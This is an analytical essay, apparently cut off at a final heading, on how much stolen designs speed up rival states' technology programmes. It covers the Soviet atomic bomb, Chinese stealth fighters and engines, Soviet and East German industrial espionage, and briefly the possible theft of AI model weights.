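# Stolen designs and industrial capacity in technology races, from the Soviet atomic bomb to AI model weights

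## What a stolen design can and cannot save

Governments that lag behind a rival in a technology have often tried to catch up by obtaining the rival's designs. The best-known case is the first Soviet atomic bomb, which drew on reports from spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first nuclear weapons. Others include the smuggled machinery behind the early American textile mills, the Tu-4 (a Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber), the Soviet bloc's copies of Western computers, the centrifuges with which Pakistan and Iran enriched uranium, and the American warhead data that congressional investigators accused China of taking. "Stolen" describes some of these only loosely. The Soviet government, for instance, interned B-29s that had landed on its territory during the war. The subject has lately come up again with artificial intelligence because a finished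 AI model is a file that an intruder could copy. By late 2026, no public report had confirmed that a state had taken the file of a leading model.

In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet atomic project, wrote to Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet security police. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) reproduces the letter. Kurchatov had spent the past month studying 3,000 pages of new material about uranium work abroad. He did not say where the pages came from, but Soviet intelligence had been supplying him with such papers since 1942. He called the situation at home "completely unsatisfactory" and singled out raw materials and the separation of uranium isotopes as the worst problems. His laboratory had begun the year before with 20 kilograms of uranium. Its first reactor, which started in December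 1946, used nearly fifty tons.

Kurchatov knew a great deal about another country's bomb but had almost none of the industrial plant he needed to build his own. It is harder than it looks to estimate how much time such knowledge saves a state in that position, and a few terms will help.

### Terms

A design is the information that specifies a product, in the form of drawings, dimensions, formulas, or a specimen that engineers can take apart and copy. A foreign bomber and a microfilm of its drawings both count as designs. Industrial capacity means the materials, machines, plants and skilled workers that a state needs to make or run the product in quantity. For a plutonium bomb, that includes uranium mines, graphite works, a reactor, a plant to extract the plutonium from the irradiated uranium and another to turn it into bomb metal. Fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium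 that every nuclear weapon needs, is the plainest example of something a document cannot supply. A state that learns the dimensions of a plutonium core from a spy still needs a reactor to make the plutonium.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people hold through practice and that drawings do not convey. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it more strictly as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so it is hard to pass on in documents or computer files. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that if one generation of bomb designers retired without training another, a later return to the work would look more like reinvention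 than copying.

E.O. Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, yet other laboratories often could not build one without the help of a Lawrence student. Even Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure that his would work. Dennis (2013) gives this example in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an essay for the CIA's journal. He calls a lack of such skill a "show slower" because it makes a weapons programme fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but does not stop it. He also points out that machines can replace some of this skill. PCR, the reaction that laboratories use to copy DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories can now buy a machine to do it. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*,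 testimony to a commission of the US Congress, sees a similar shift in companies that are writing down their procedures for AI agents to use. This moves know-how from engineers' heads to servers, where hackers can reach it.

The pacing constraint is the slowest necessary step, which determines when the whole project finishes. Project managers have a related term, the critical path, for the longest unbroken chain of tasks in a schedule. GAO's *Best Practice 6*, guidance from the US government's auditors, illustrates it with the last stage of building a house. The floors take six days, the kitchen cabinets two and the plumbing fixtures three, eleven in total. The laundry-room cabinets take one day, but fitters install them while others work on the kitchen. If the laundry-room cabinets were already in place, this stage would still take eleven days.

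A chokepoint is a material, machine or part with so few suppliers that withholding it can stop a rival. The usual example today is the machine that prints the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Lohn points out that this machine is hard to build even with stolen designs, and that keeping it running takes decades of experience. A pacing constraint slows a program, but a determined government can often overcome it by spending more. Money may not overcome a chokepoint, because someone else controls the supply.

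Model weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that make up a finished AI model. They are stored in a file, and a copy works as well as the original. Inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Compute is the number of AI chips available for training or inference, and the amount of calculation they can do. Two companies with identical weights can offer very different services if one has ten thousand chips and the other has a hundred. A thief who has the weights but cannot buy chips, for example because of export restrictions, is in a position similar to Kurchatov's, though the file is closer to a finished machine than to a drawing of one.

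### How much time a theft saves

Suppose a state needs D years to work out a design and C years to build the capacity to make the product. The project takes D + C years if the state cannot start building until the design is complete, but only the longer of D and C if it does both at the same time.

A theft shortens the design work from D to a smaller figure, d, but seldom to zero, because the thief's own scientists have to check the material and learn to use it. Kovalchuk and colleagues argue that the intelligence reports would have been useless without further calculations and proofs by Soviet physicists. Kurchatov could not tell those physicists that the reports existed. According to the historian David Holloway, quoted in Carnegie Corporation (1995), he steered them by suggesting promising lines of research in meetings and seminars.

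Suppose D = 3, C = 4 and d = 1, in years. If the steps follow one another, the theft shortens the project from seven years to five. If they run side by side, the project takes four years with or without the theft, because the step that takes C years is the longer one in both cases.

Most real projects fall somewhere between. Builders can usually start once the early decisions, such as the type of reactor and the site, are firm, while the designers finish the rest. Let s be the length of that early design stage. The project then takes s + C, or D if D is longer. If s is one year, the project takes five years without theft. A theft that shortens all the design work in the same proportion, from three years to one, cuts s to four months, so the project takes four years and four months. The theft saves two years of design work but shortens the project by only eight months.

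A stolen design saves more time when the design takes longer than the plant. If D = 5 and C = 2 and the two jobs run side by side, a theft that cuts the design work to one year shortens the project from five years to two. The theft takes four years off the design work but only three off the project, because the plant still takes two years. As GAO notes, "The critical path is not constant," and once it runs through the plant, further help with the design saves no more time.

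A stolen design can often reduce C too, contrary to the assumption so far, because it shows which plant to build and which routes to skip. A state that does not know whether to get its fissile material from a graphite reactor, a heavy-water reactor or an isotope separation plant may have to start on all of them, and Kurchatov's laboratory did pursue them all at once in 1943. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, the graphite reactor was expected to produce plutonium a year earlier than the heavy-water one. They credit that judgement to Soviet experiments and a study of Soviet industry, so the year shows how much time the right route can save, not what the spies contributed. They estimate that the intelligence as a whole also saved about a year. All three work at the Kurchatov Institute, which descends from Kurchatov's laboratory and has some reason to prefer a modest estimate of what the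 spies contributed.

Suppose the theft in the worked example also cuts C from four years to three. The table gives the project's length in years.

| | No theft (design 3, building 4) | Theft shortens the design (design 1, building 4) | Theft also shortens the building (design 1, building 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building waits for the whole design | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Building starts a third of the way through the design | 5 | 4⅓ | 3⅓ |
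| Both run side by side | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In the bottom row, the whole value of the theft comes from what the builders learn from it, so counting only the months the designers saved would miss it.

A stolen design can be useful even when it saves no time. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, the paper that set out the mathematics of the critical-path method, gives each task a cost as well as a duration. The theft frees money and scientists that the government may be able to move to whatever is holding up the project. How much that helps depends on the bottleneck, since theoretical physicists, for example, can do little to speed up uranium mining.

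The value of a stolen design also depends on D, which may be short for some products. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons, and no access to secrets, to produce a credible bomb design. If a small team can do that from open literature, a spy who delivers a basic design has saved his country less than the secrecy around it would suggest. But the three only had to design the bomb on paper, not obtain plutonium for it. By contrast, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern military technology is so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. In the terms used here, d has risen towards D, and C has also grown.

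The time a stolen design saves is the difference between when a state reached a capability and when it would have done so without the design. The second date is always an estimate, and the choice of estimate can affect the answer more than anything in the archives. American officials and scientists had agreed that the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, as Houghton relates in a University of Maryland study of American intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. That four-year gap doesn't show that espionage saved four years, because the forecast could have been wrong for other reasons, such as a low opinion of Soviet industry.

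### First unit, production rate and next generation

The formulas above give the date of the first unit. Historians argue about that date most, but it can be a poor guide to how many units follow. In August 1945 the United States had enough uranium-235 for one bomb, the one it dropped on Hiroshima, and according to Dennis it could not have had enough for another before January 1946. The design was finished, but the separation plants needed time to produce more uranium-235. Dennis takes a similar view of Iraq, whose programme before the 1991 Gulf War relied on calutrons, the electromagnetic separators that the Americans had used in the 1940s. He thinks Iraq might have built a bomb in time, but with calutrons it "was never going to be a major builder of nuclear weapons".

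A stolen design moves the whole production schedule forward by a fixed amount, while the size of the plant sets how fast the arsenal grows once production starts. If a plant turns out two units a year, the twenty-first unit arrives ten years after the first. In the sequential version of the worked example, that means year 17 without the theft and year 15 with it. A plant twice the size, if it took no longer to build, would deliver the twenty-first unit in year 12 without any theft. A state that wants one bomb for deterrence should therefore value the same drawings very differently from a state that wants hundreds.

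Having a design is also different from being able to design the next generation. In 1952 the United States founded a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, which had designed the first bombs, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. Dennis attributes the failures partly to ambition, since the newcomers wanted weapons completely unlike those of Los Alamos and tried novel materials and techniques. The episode is therefore poor evidence about copying, but better evidence that documents on old weapons are not enough to design a new kind.

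Dennis estimates that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only about fifty such people even at the height of the Cold War. A state that copies a design may gain some of this skill. In his account, Soviet engineers had to reinvent the processes behind the American plans, and people who have reinvented a process understand it. A state that only runs a finished product it bought or stole has less chance to learn. Lohn lists model weights, training know-how and chips as separate things China might want to steal from American AI companies. Someone who takes only the weights can run today's model, but doesn't get the chips to run it for millions of users or the know-how to train its successor.

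## The case that industry, not secrets, sets the pace

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described an "advantage of backwardness", in which a country that develops late can use what others have already discovered. International relations scholars have generally assumed the same is true of weapons. In 2019, when former American officials were warning that Chinese hackers might steal US military research, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that most of this advantage had disappeared. In their view, a rival catches up only as fast as it builds laboratories, factories and experience, and stolen files do little to speed this up.

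### What a copier must already have

They argue that a copier has an advantage over an inventor only if it can cheaply obtain the capacity to use a foreign design and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. Both conditions held for industrial countries in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but products have since become much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Any part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts. An aircraft with 300 components has about 45,000 possible pairs of them, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

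Anyone copying a design needs what Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity: laboratories, test ranges, production plant, skilled workers and knowledge from earlier projects. Civilian industry used to supply much of it. Rolls-Royce, a car maker, was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting work on one in the First World War. A modern car factory could not do the same, because weapons now demand a precision that few other products need. Radar can detect a stealth aircraft more easily if the heads of three screws protrude from its skin, even by less than an eighth of an inch.

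Their clearest example of a theft that ran into this problem is the Walker spy ring, which helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. Making them took computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviet Union could build, so even with the stolen design, its progress was limited by its machine tools.

Know-how also spreads less easily than it once did, they argue, because it is now tacit and divided among many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could bring only a small part of what they knew. In the 1990s the United States set out to refurbish warheads containing Fogbank, the code name for a secret material it had made in the 1980s. Few records survived, and most of the staff had retired or left. Remaking the material took about ten years. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, their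 2019 piece in The Washington Post, gives the cost as $69 million, while their article gives it as more than $90 million.

They also cite the F-22, an American stealth fighter whose production stopped in 2011. Six years later, the US Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of what the country had paid for 194 aircraft. Secrecy was not an obstacle in either case, so both are good evidence that drawings are not enough. But the F-22 estimate is less informative about skill, because it also includes the cost of tools and suppliers.

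### The Dreadnought and the F-22

To test the argument, Gilli and Gilli compared two rising powers, Germany and China, that tried to copy the leading weapon of their day. They chose China because, if stolen knowledge made weapons easy to copy, China should have copied one easily. Its economy grew by about 3,000 percent between 1991 and 2017, against 88 percent for Germany between 1890 and 1916. Chinese hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117, an earlier American stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999, and Russian engineers trained its workers to build the Su-27 fighter.

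Germany had far less help. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a turbine-driven battleship with an all-big-gun armament, which made every existing battleship obsolete. German yards had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept designing obsolete ships until late 1905, and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, had obstructed research on turbines. Yet Germany copied the ship within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets had similar hit rates, 2.45 percent for British shells and 2.3 percent for German ones.

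The German case supports the industrial view more directly than it supports the argument about complexity. The steelmaker Krupp was already producing six-inch armour about as strong as British eight-inch plate, and the German chemical industry could supply better propellants. The navy had the secret for two years without using it, but when it decided to build, Germany already had most of the industry it needed. When China started work on a stealth aircraft in the late 1990s, it could produce only Soviet fighters of the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference between the two outcomes may therefore come from where each country started, not from a century of growing complexity.

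China tested the J-20, its counterpart to the F-22, in 2010 and commissioned it in 2017, about twenty years after work began. The F-22 had taken roughly as long. Gilli and Gilli put the cost of a J-20 at $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for an F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, though their figures give 16 to 30 percent. They also judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22, with forward wings that make it easier to see on radar, troublesome flight software and weak engines.

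But a country that takes as long to copy a design as the inventor took to create it may still have saved time. One that began with 1960s fighters might have needed thirty years without the stolen data. The article doesn't estimate this saving. It gives good grounds for thinking that a thief still has to build the industry, but much weaker grounds for the claim in the journal's summary that imitation saves neither time nor money. The article's own conclusion is milder: "We are not claiming that China or other countries are destined to fail". It denies that a rising power can catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. If the article is right about the trend, Stalin's engineers should have found it easier to copy the B-29 than the Soviet bloc later found it to copy Western computers.

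### What bomb designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi, the Edinburgh sociologists who argued that the world could lose the skill of making nuclear weapons, had come to a similar view of copying in 1995, with the history of Los Alamos as part of their evidence. The physicist Robert Serber's lectures to the laboratory's first recruits in April 1943 show that the idea of the bomb was essentially complete by then. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, an article for the Independent, that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join because the task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

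MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the 1990s the designers were using computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions, but they insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. This evidence should be discounted somewhat, because the interviewees were telling outsiders that their own skill was irreplaceable at a time when many of them feared a permanent ban on nuclear tests.

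The remaining evidence comes from countries that tried to repeat the American work. Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had helped to build it. Both countries set out to copy the bomb but took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it, and the British ended with a significantly different design. MacKenzie writes that the two programmes have "more of the characteristics of reinvention than of simple copying". The longer timelines alone cannot prove this, since both countries also had to produce plutonium. Iraq is a clearer example because it could buy much of its equipment abroad and still needed time to learn how to run it.

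MacKenzie gives reasons not to push the argument too far. Newcomers can learn from earlier programmes how hard the job is. A country can draw relevant skills from civilian nuclear power or other military work. And a state content with a crude weapon may find a simpler route, as South Africa to some extent did. So a country that steals a design and has a good civilian nuclear industry may have fewer gaps to fill than the Soviet and British histories suggest. Gilli and Gilli think neighbouring industries no longer help much with combat aircraft, but that does not settle whether they help with other products.

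### Objections

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Gilli and Gilli had criticised by name, had warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable". Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) responded to the article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal, and Gilli and Gilli replied in the same exchange.

Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat that some production techniques require long experience, however determined a government is. He was answering the most common objection, that a determined government will find a way. China had been working on this class of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on it in a decade, but its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

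In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military technology, objected to comparing the Dreadnought with stealth. He argued that the ship was easier to copy because it rearranged existing technologies, while stealth came from cutting-edge research. He suggested precision-guided weapons as a better modern parallel, and China seems to have mastered those more effectively than stealth.

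*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), a reply in several parts published in The Diplomat, argues that the Dreadnought also relied on very new components, such as turbines and armour steel, while the F-22 refined earlier ones. It says the F-117 reflected as much radar energy as a golf ball and the F-22 as much as a metal marble, which it calls an improvement, not a revolution. It also concedes that its theory concerns change over 150 years and that, within any one period, some innovations are harder to copy than others. So even if copying has become harder on average, a thief might do well with guided missiles and badly with stealth fighters in the same decade.

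Farley had also pointed out that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. According to the second part of the reply in The Diplomat, second place may be worth little, because a couple of loose fasteners can make a stealth aircraft detectable. This is a fair point about a war with the United States but a weaker one about China's neighbours, most of whom fly older aircraft.

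### China's engines since 2019

The argument was easiest to check for jet engines. China designed the J-20 around the WS-15 engine, and a WS-15 exploded in a ground test in 2015. In 2018 an anonymous source quoted by Gilli and Gilli said there was "no fundamental solution" to the engine's problems.

China found one, or at least something good enough to build. Kadidal and Narayanan, in *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*, report that an official of the state engine company declared it ready in March 2023. That was early, since the first J-20 with the new engines seems to have flown only on 29 June of that year, according to Aviation Week's *China May Have Flown J-20 With Domestic WS-15 Engines*. Reports came in December 2025 that the improved version, the J-20A, had entered serial production. The next month the manufacturer released pictures of a J-20A with what looked like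 WS-15 exhausts, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026). By March, footage showed at least three of these aircraft in the yellow primer that Chinese factories use before delivery, although the state news agency Xinhua called them prototypes, according to The EurAsian Times (2026).

Photographs of exhaust nozzles do not show an engine's thrust or how many hours it runs between overhauls. Reliability had been the weak point of the older Chinese engine, the WS-10, which at one stage reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty flying hours, against four hundred for the engine of the Russian Su-27. The industry appears to have learned since then. Janes, the defence publisher, assesses that China has fitted a version of the WS-10 to production models of its carrier-based fighter, and takes this as a sign that the engine has matured.

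According to 19FortyFive, a website on military affairs, the WS-10's designers drew partly on the maintenance and technical papers of a Russian engine, the AL-31. The papers gave them a starting point, but the WS-10 still had so many problems that China overhauled quality control across the whole industry around 2011.

China got its J-20 stealth fighter in 2017 without waiting for the intended engine, the WS-15, which came about eight years later. Early aircraft flew with Russian AL-31s and later ones with the WS-10. Defence Security Asia reports that China expanded the fleet rapidly even though these engines could not sustain supersonic flight without afterburners, which burn a lot of fuel and make an aircraft easier to detect by its heat. The WS-15 would have been a chokepoint if China had been unable to buy a substitute or make a poorer one.

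The record on engines therefore shows a long delay, not a barrier. Serial production came ten years after the explosion, fourteen years after the last of the three Pentagon thefts and twenty years after the F-22 became operational. Outsiders can judge the rest of the aircraft less well. An opinion article in Asia Times argues that neither China nor Russia can test its aircraft realistically and that nobody should take their stealth for granted. Published photographs also reveal little about flight software or radar. The doubts of 2019 on those points remain unresolved.

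### What would prove the view wrong

Andrea Gilli told Gady that some countries might catch up "with time", but the argument can't be tested unless someone says how much time. Suppose that in 2027 hackers steal the complete drawings of an American jet engine a generation ahead of anything their own country makes. If industry sets the pace, the country should not have that engine in series production before the late 2030s, going by the ten years China needed after 2015 with prototypes already running. Production within five years, the time Germany took to match the Dreadnought, would be strong evidence that complex technology can still be copied quickly. The test would not be valid if the country also bought the production line or hired the engineers, because it would then have obtained more than secrets.

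If this view is right, a close follower should also gain more years from a given stolen file than a distant one. The Washington Post article says that stolen data helps most when a country is "almost there", with one or a few problems left. Engineers on the F-117 estimated that the last 10 percent of the work took 40 percent of the cost, so the answer to a single late problem could be worth a great deal. It would count against this view if countries with little relevant industry regularly gained as much as close followers. Someone would have to assess each country's industry before the result was known. Otherwise, a defender of the view could explain any quick success by saying that the thief must have been almost there.

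## The case that stolen designs change races

Soviet leaders evidently thought they could gain from spying on foreign laboratories, which would be of little use if industry alone set the pace. By the early 1980s their Military Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year for Western documents and equipment, and it kept about half a billion rubles a year in reserve to pay for them. Its members made these requests with a good idea of what Soviet factories could and could not make, because the commission oversaw the development of every Soviet weapon.

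### What a thief learns

Research is expensive partly because many attempts fail. A thief who copies a working design pays for the spying but not for the failures. The gain should therefore be largest early in a project, when engineers know least about what will work.

A stolen design shows that the product works, but this is often already obvious. After Hiroshima, nobody needed a spy to know that an atomic bomb was possible. The proof is more useful when the product is secret, or when the thief's own planners have never thought of it. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), Western material led the Soviet Union to start several hundred research projects a year on topics it had not been considering. The Pentagon published this paper without naming its authors, but Robert Gates, who was in charge of analysis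 at the CIA, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that it came from the agency, remarking that the recipient might "find the graphics and style familiar".

Documents can also help a thief avoid dead ends. In *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Lewis (2014) points out that defence companies' databases record design changes, test results and how engineers solved production problems. Someone who copies such a database gets much of the project's history along with the final drawings. This weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, at least for companies that write a lot down, though Lewis adds that the data became more valuable to China as it trained people who could understand it.

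A thief may also learn which machines to build. In the early 1980s the Soviet electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design. According to the Pentagon paper, this saved several hundred man-years of work.

Stolen designs can be cheap to obtain. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved them five years in developing a new aircraft radar, and the equivalent research would have cost $55 million in the United States. By comparison, the VPK allotted a little over 50,000 rubles, or about $140,000, for documents on the American space shuttle's control system.

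### The Soviet collectors' accounts

Much of what outsiders know about this programme began with Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. He was an engineer who evaluated material for Directorate T, the KGB's branch for scientific espionage. The KGB called the directorate's officers abroad Line X. Weiss (1996) writes in *Duping the Soviets* that Vetrov photographed 4,000 KGB documents for the French, and that President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents included summary reports on what Directorate T had been asked for, what it had delivered and what it still lacked. The Pentagon paper gives the source of its figures only as information that the United States and its allies had obtained directly, which probably includes Vetrov's.

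Design bureaus in twelve defence industries requested items, and the VPK compiled the requests into a list that gave each item a priority, a spending limit and one or more agencies to collect it. For example, it marked memory units for a cruise missile's computer "most critical" because Soviet engineers had trouble making reliable ones. The KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the trade ministry, scientific bodies and the East European services then tried to obtain the items. The ministries evaluated what they received, and the VPK reported yearly to the Communist Party's Central Committee.

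The two American accounts differ on how often the collectors succeeded. Weiss, who read Vetrov's material as a member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, says Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests. According to the Pentagon paper, all the collectors together met about a third each year, wholly or in part. Both figures may be right, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If the collectors met a third of the outstanding requests every year, they would have met about 70 percent of any year's list after three years.

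Most of what the collectors gathered was of little consequence, but secret sources were most important for the few items that mattered. The collectors brought in about 100,000 documents a year, some 90 percent of them unclassified, and Soviet researchers used only about a fifth. Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully met over 3,500 requests, of which the Soviets judged 5 to 10 percent to be the most significant for military research. The intelligence services and their East European partners supplied the material for about 90 percent of these most significant requests.

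The ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs over those five years. Two of them, whose products included tanks and aircraft, accounted for almost half a billion of that, equal to more than 100,000 man-years of research. The VPK's reserve for purchases came to about 2.5 billion rubles over the same period. The VPK may not have spent the whole reserve, and the claimed savings covered only part of what it acquired, but the accounts do not show that the programme paid for itself financially.

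Soviet officials also had reasons to exaggerate, since large reported savings made ministers look efficient and reflected well on the spies who had made them possible. The Pentagon paper concedes that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings "to enhance their role", but considers these estimates conservative because they seem to have counted running costs such as salaries and left out capital. American officials also had a reason to favour large figures. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, was pressing for tighter export controls when he presented the paper, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1985) he said that the West was "subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union".

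Western technology helped about 5,000 Soviet projects each year. Of these, 66 percent reached a higher technical level, while only 27 percent skipped or shortened a stage of research. Another 5 percent were new projects, and 2 percent changed direction. For projects that saved time, the claimed saving was up to two years for well-advanced research and up to five years for research at an early stage.

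Yet the Pentagon paper also says that the basic time for fielding advanced Soviet weapons "remains about the same". Perhaps something other than research set the schedule, so faster research did not bring the final date forward. Or perhaps the designers used the time they saved to build something better. The paper supports the second explanation, saying that Western technology allowed the Soviets to field more sophisticated weapons. The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, which reproduces a secret estimate of Soviet technology, adds that using Western designs cut costs and freed Soviet resources. Either way, the Soviet accounts are better evidence that theft improves weapons than that it delivers them sooner.

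As well as collecting documents, the Soviet Union ran a separate programme to divert Western manufacturing equipment into its production lines. Between the early 1970s and early 1980s it obtained more than 2,500 pieces of equipment for making microelectronics. It would not have needed to smuggle these machines if drawings had been enough.

Relying on theft also exposed the Soviet Union to sabotage. Weiss says that in January 1982 he proposed to CIA director William Casey that the agency use Vetrov's list of unmet requests to supply Line X with goods that would pass inspection and fail later. By his account, doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, faulty turbines into a gas pipeline and defective plans into chemical plants. His claim that the operation "was never detected" needs some caution, because he is describing the success of his own idea. But a stolen design may lead a thief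 who cannot check it into a dead end instead of helping to avoid one. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) says that Soviet acquisitions often led to dead ends even without sabotage.

### East German spies and East German factories

Results in factories are better evidence than claims by intelligence collectors. The best evidence on results comes from East Germany, whose Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in Western companies. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (*American Economic Review*, 2020), Glitz and Meyersson examined whether the East German industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with their West German counterparts.

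Their data came from a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It lists 189,725 items that the Stasi received between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, a source and keywords describing its contents. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), a working paper with the same title, describes how they linked these items to industries. They assigned as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to sixteen sectors, such as chemicals or machine building. This placed 151,627 items in at least one sector, and two-thirds of those concerned computers, electronics or office machines. The network had 2,968 informants, but half of them delivered four items or fewer.

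For each sector they estimated total factor productivity, the output that an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. Their main equation, in words, is:

change in gap over three years = ρ × (stolen items ÷ output) + η × (difference in patents ÷ output) − θ × (gap at the start) + sector effect + period effect

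Stolen items and patents are totals for the preceding three years, because factories need time to use new information. The patents stand in for each side's own research. The sector effect accounts for an industry that was always falling behind, and the period effect accounts for a bad few years across the whole economy. A negative ρ means that stolen information narrowed the gap.

"Industrial Espionage and Productivity" estimates that each additional item of intelligence per million euros of output narrowed the logarithmic productivity gap between West and East Germany by 0.049 (ρ = −0.049). Across sectors and years, East German industry received an average of about 1.5 items per million euros of output in three years, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Receiving one standard deviation more narrowed a sector's gap by a further 0.069, lowering the ratio of West to East German productivity by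 about 7 percent. This was roughly a fifteenth of the average gap, which was about 1.03 in logarithms.

It was harder to tell whether the spying itself narrowed the gap between East and West German industries. If a West German industry was inventing quickly, spies would have found more to steal just as the gap was widening, so a simple comparison would understate the effect of spying. The Stasi may also have sent spies to industries that the government already expected to catch up or fall behind, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

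Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this by looking for changes in the flow of information that were unrelated to an industry's prospects. First, they counted only items from informants already in place at the start of the period, so that later events could not have influenced whom the Stasi recruited. Second, they used cases where informants suddenly stopped delivering. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison. Neither is conclusive. For example, an informant might have stopped delivering because his company had little left worth stealing.

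The researchers also ran placebo tests. If the Stasi had simply collected most in industries where West Germany happened to be slowing down, other rich countries should have gained on West Germany in the same industries, but they did not. East Germany was also a good subject because the Western trade embargo had closed off most of the usual ways technology spreads, such as imports and foreign investment, which left fewer rival explanations to rule out.

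The published paper estimates that, without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. In the June 2017 version, the average gap in 1989 was 189 percent and would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage, which works out to a share only about 2 percent lower. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, summarised another 2017 version that gave 10.3 percent. Averages across sectors make such conversions rough, but the estimate clearly depends on choices that the researchers changed between drafts.

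ITIF also reports that a programme costing €11 million yielded €5.8 billion, a return of over 500 to 1. The ratio is so large that the €11 million almost certainly covers only the spies' budget, not the engineers and machines that turned their reports into products.

In the study, a few high-quality items produced most of the gain, which is consistent with the Soviet ministries' own rankings. The gain was largest in sectors close to West Germany's level, as Gilli and Gilli would expect of close followers. Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics company with a long history, is a good example of a capable recipient. The Stasi supplied it with material worth more than 8 million Deutsche Mark between 1977 and 1989 and opened a branch office inside the company.

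Espionage also crowded out East Germany's own research, as measured by patent applications. The historian Kristie Macrakis had concluded from Stasi files that the effort failed, because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and money went into stealing instead of inventing. Glitz and Meyersson agree about the harm to research but think the programme succeeded overall. The CIA's *Prospects for Soviet Military Technology and Research and Development* similarly judges that dependence on the West might stunt Soviet capabilities, but that the Soviets seemed to find this acceptable.

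The patent figures may overstate the damage to the country's own research, since a company that has built on stolen work can hardly patent it. However, the main equation compares industries with similar patenting, so its estimate of what the spies contributed does not subtract the research they displaced. A country that stopped spying would presumably do more research of its own.

The study cannot show how many years any theft saved, because it measures the efficiency of whole industries, not when products appeared. It also provides little evidence about weapons, since its sixteen sectors leave out the military and aerospace. East Germany was unusually well placed to use what it stole, because it shared a language with its target and its workers' skills transferred well to the West German economy after unification. A poorer country with the same files might have gained much less. At the end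 of the period, West German industry was still almost three times as productive on average, so the spying narrowed the gap without changing who was ahead.

### Why China may make better use of theft

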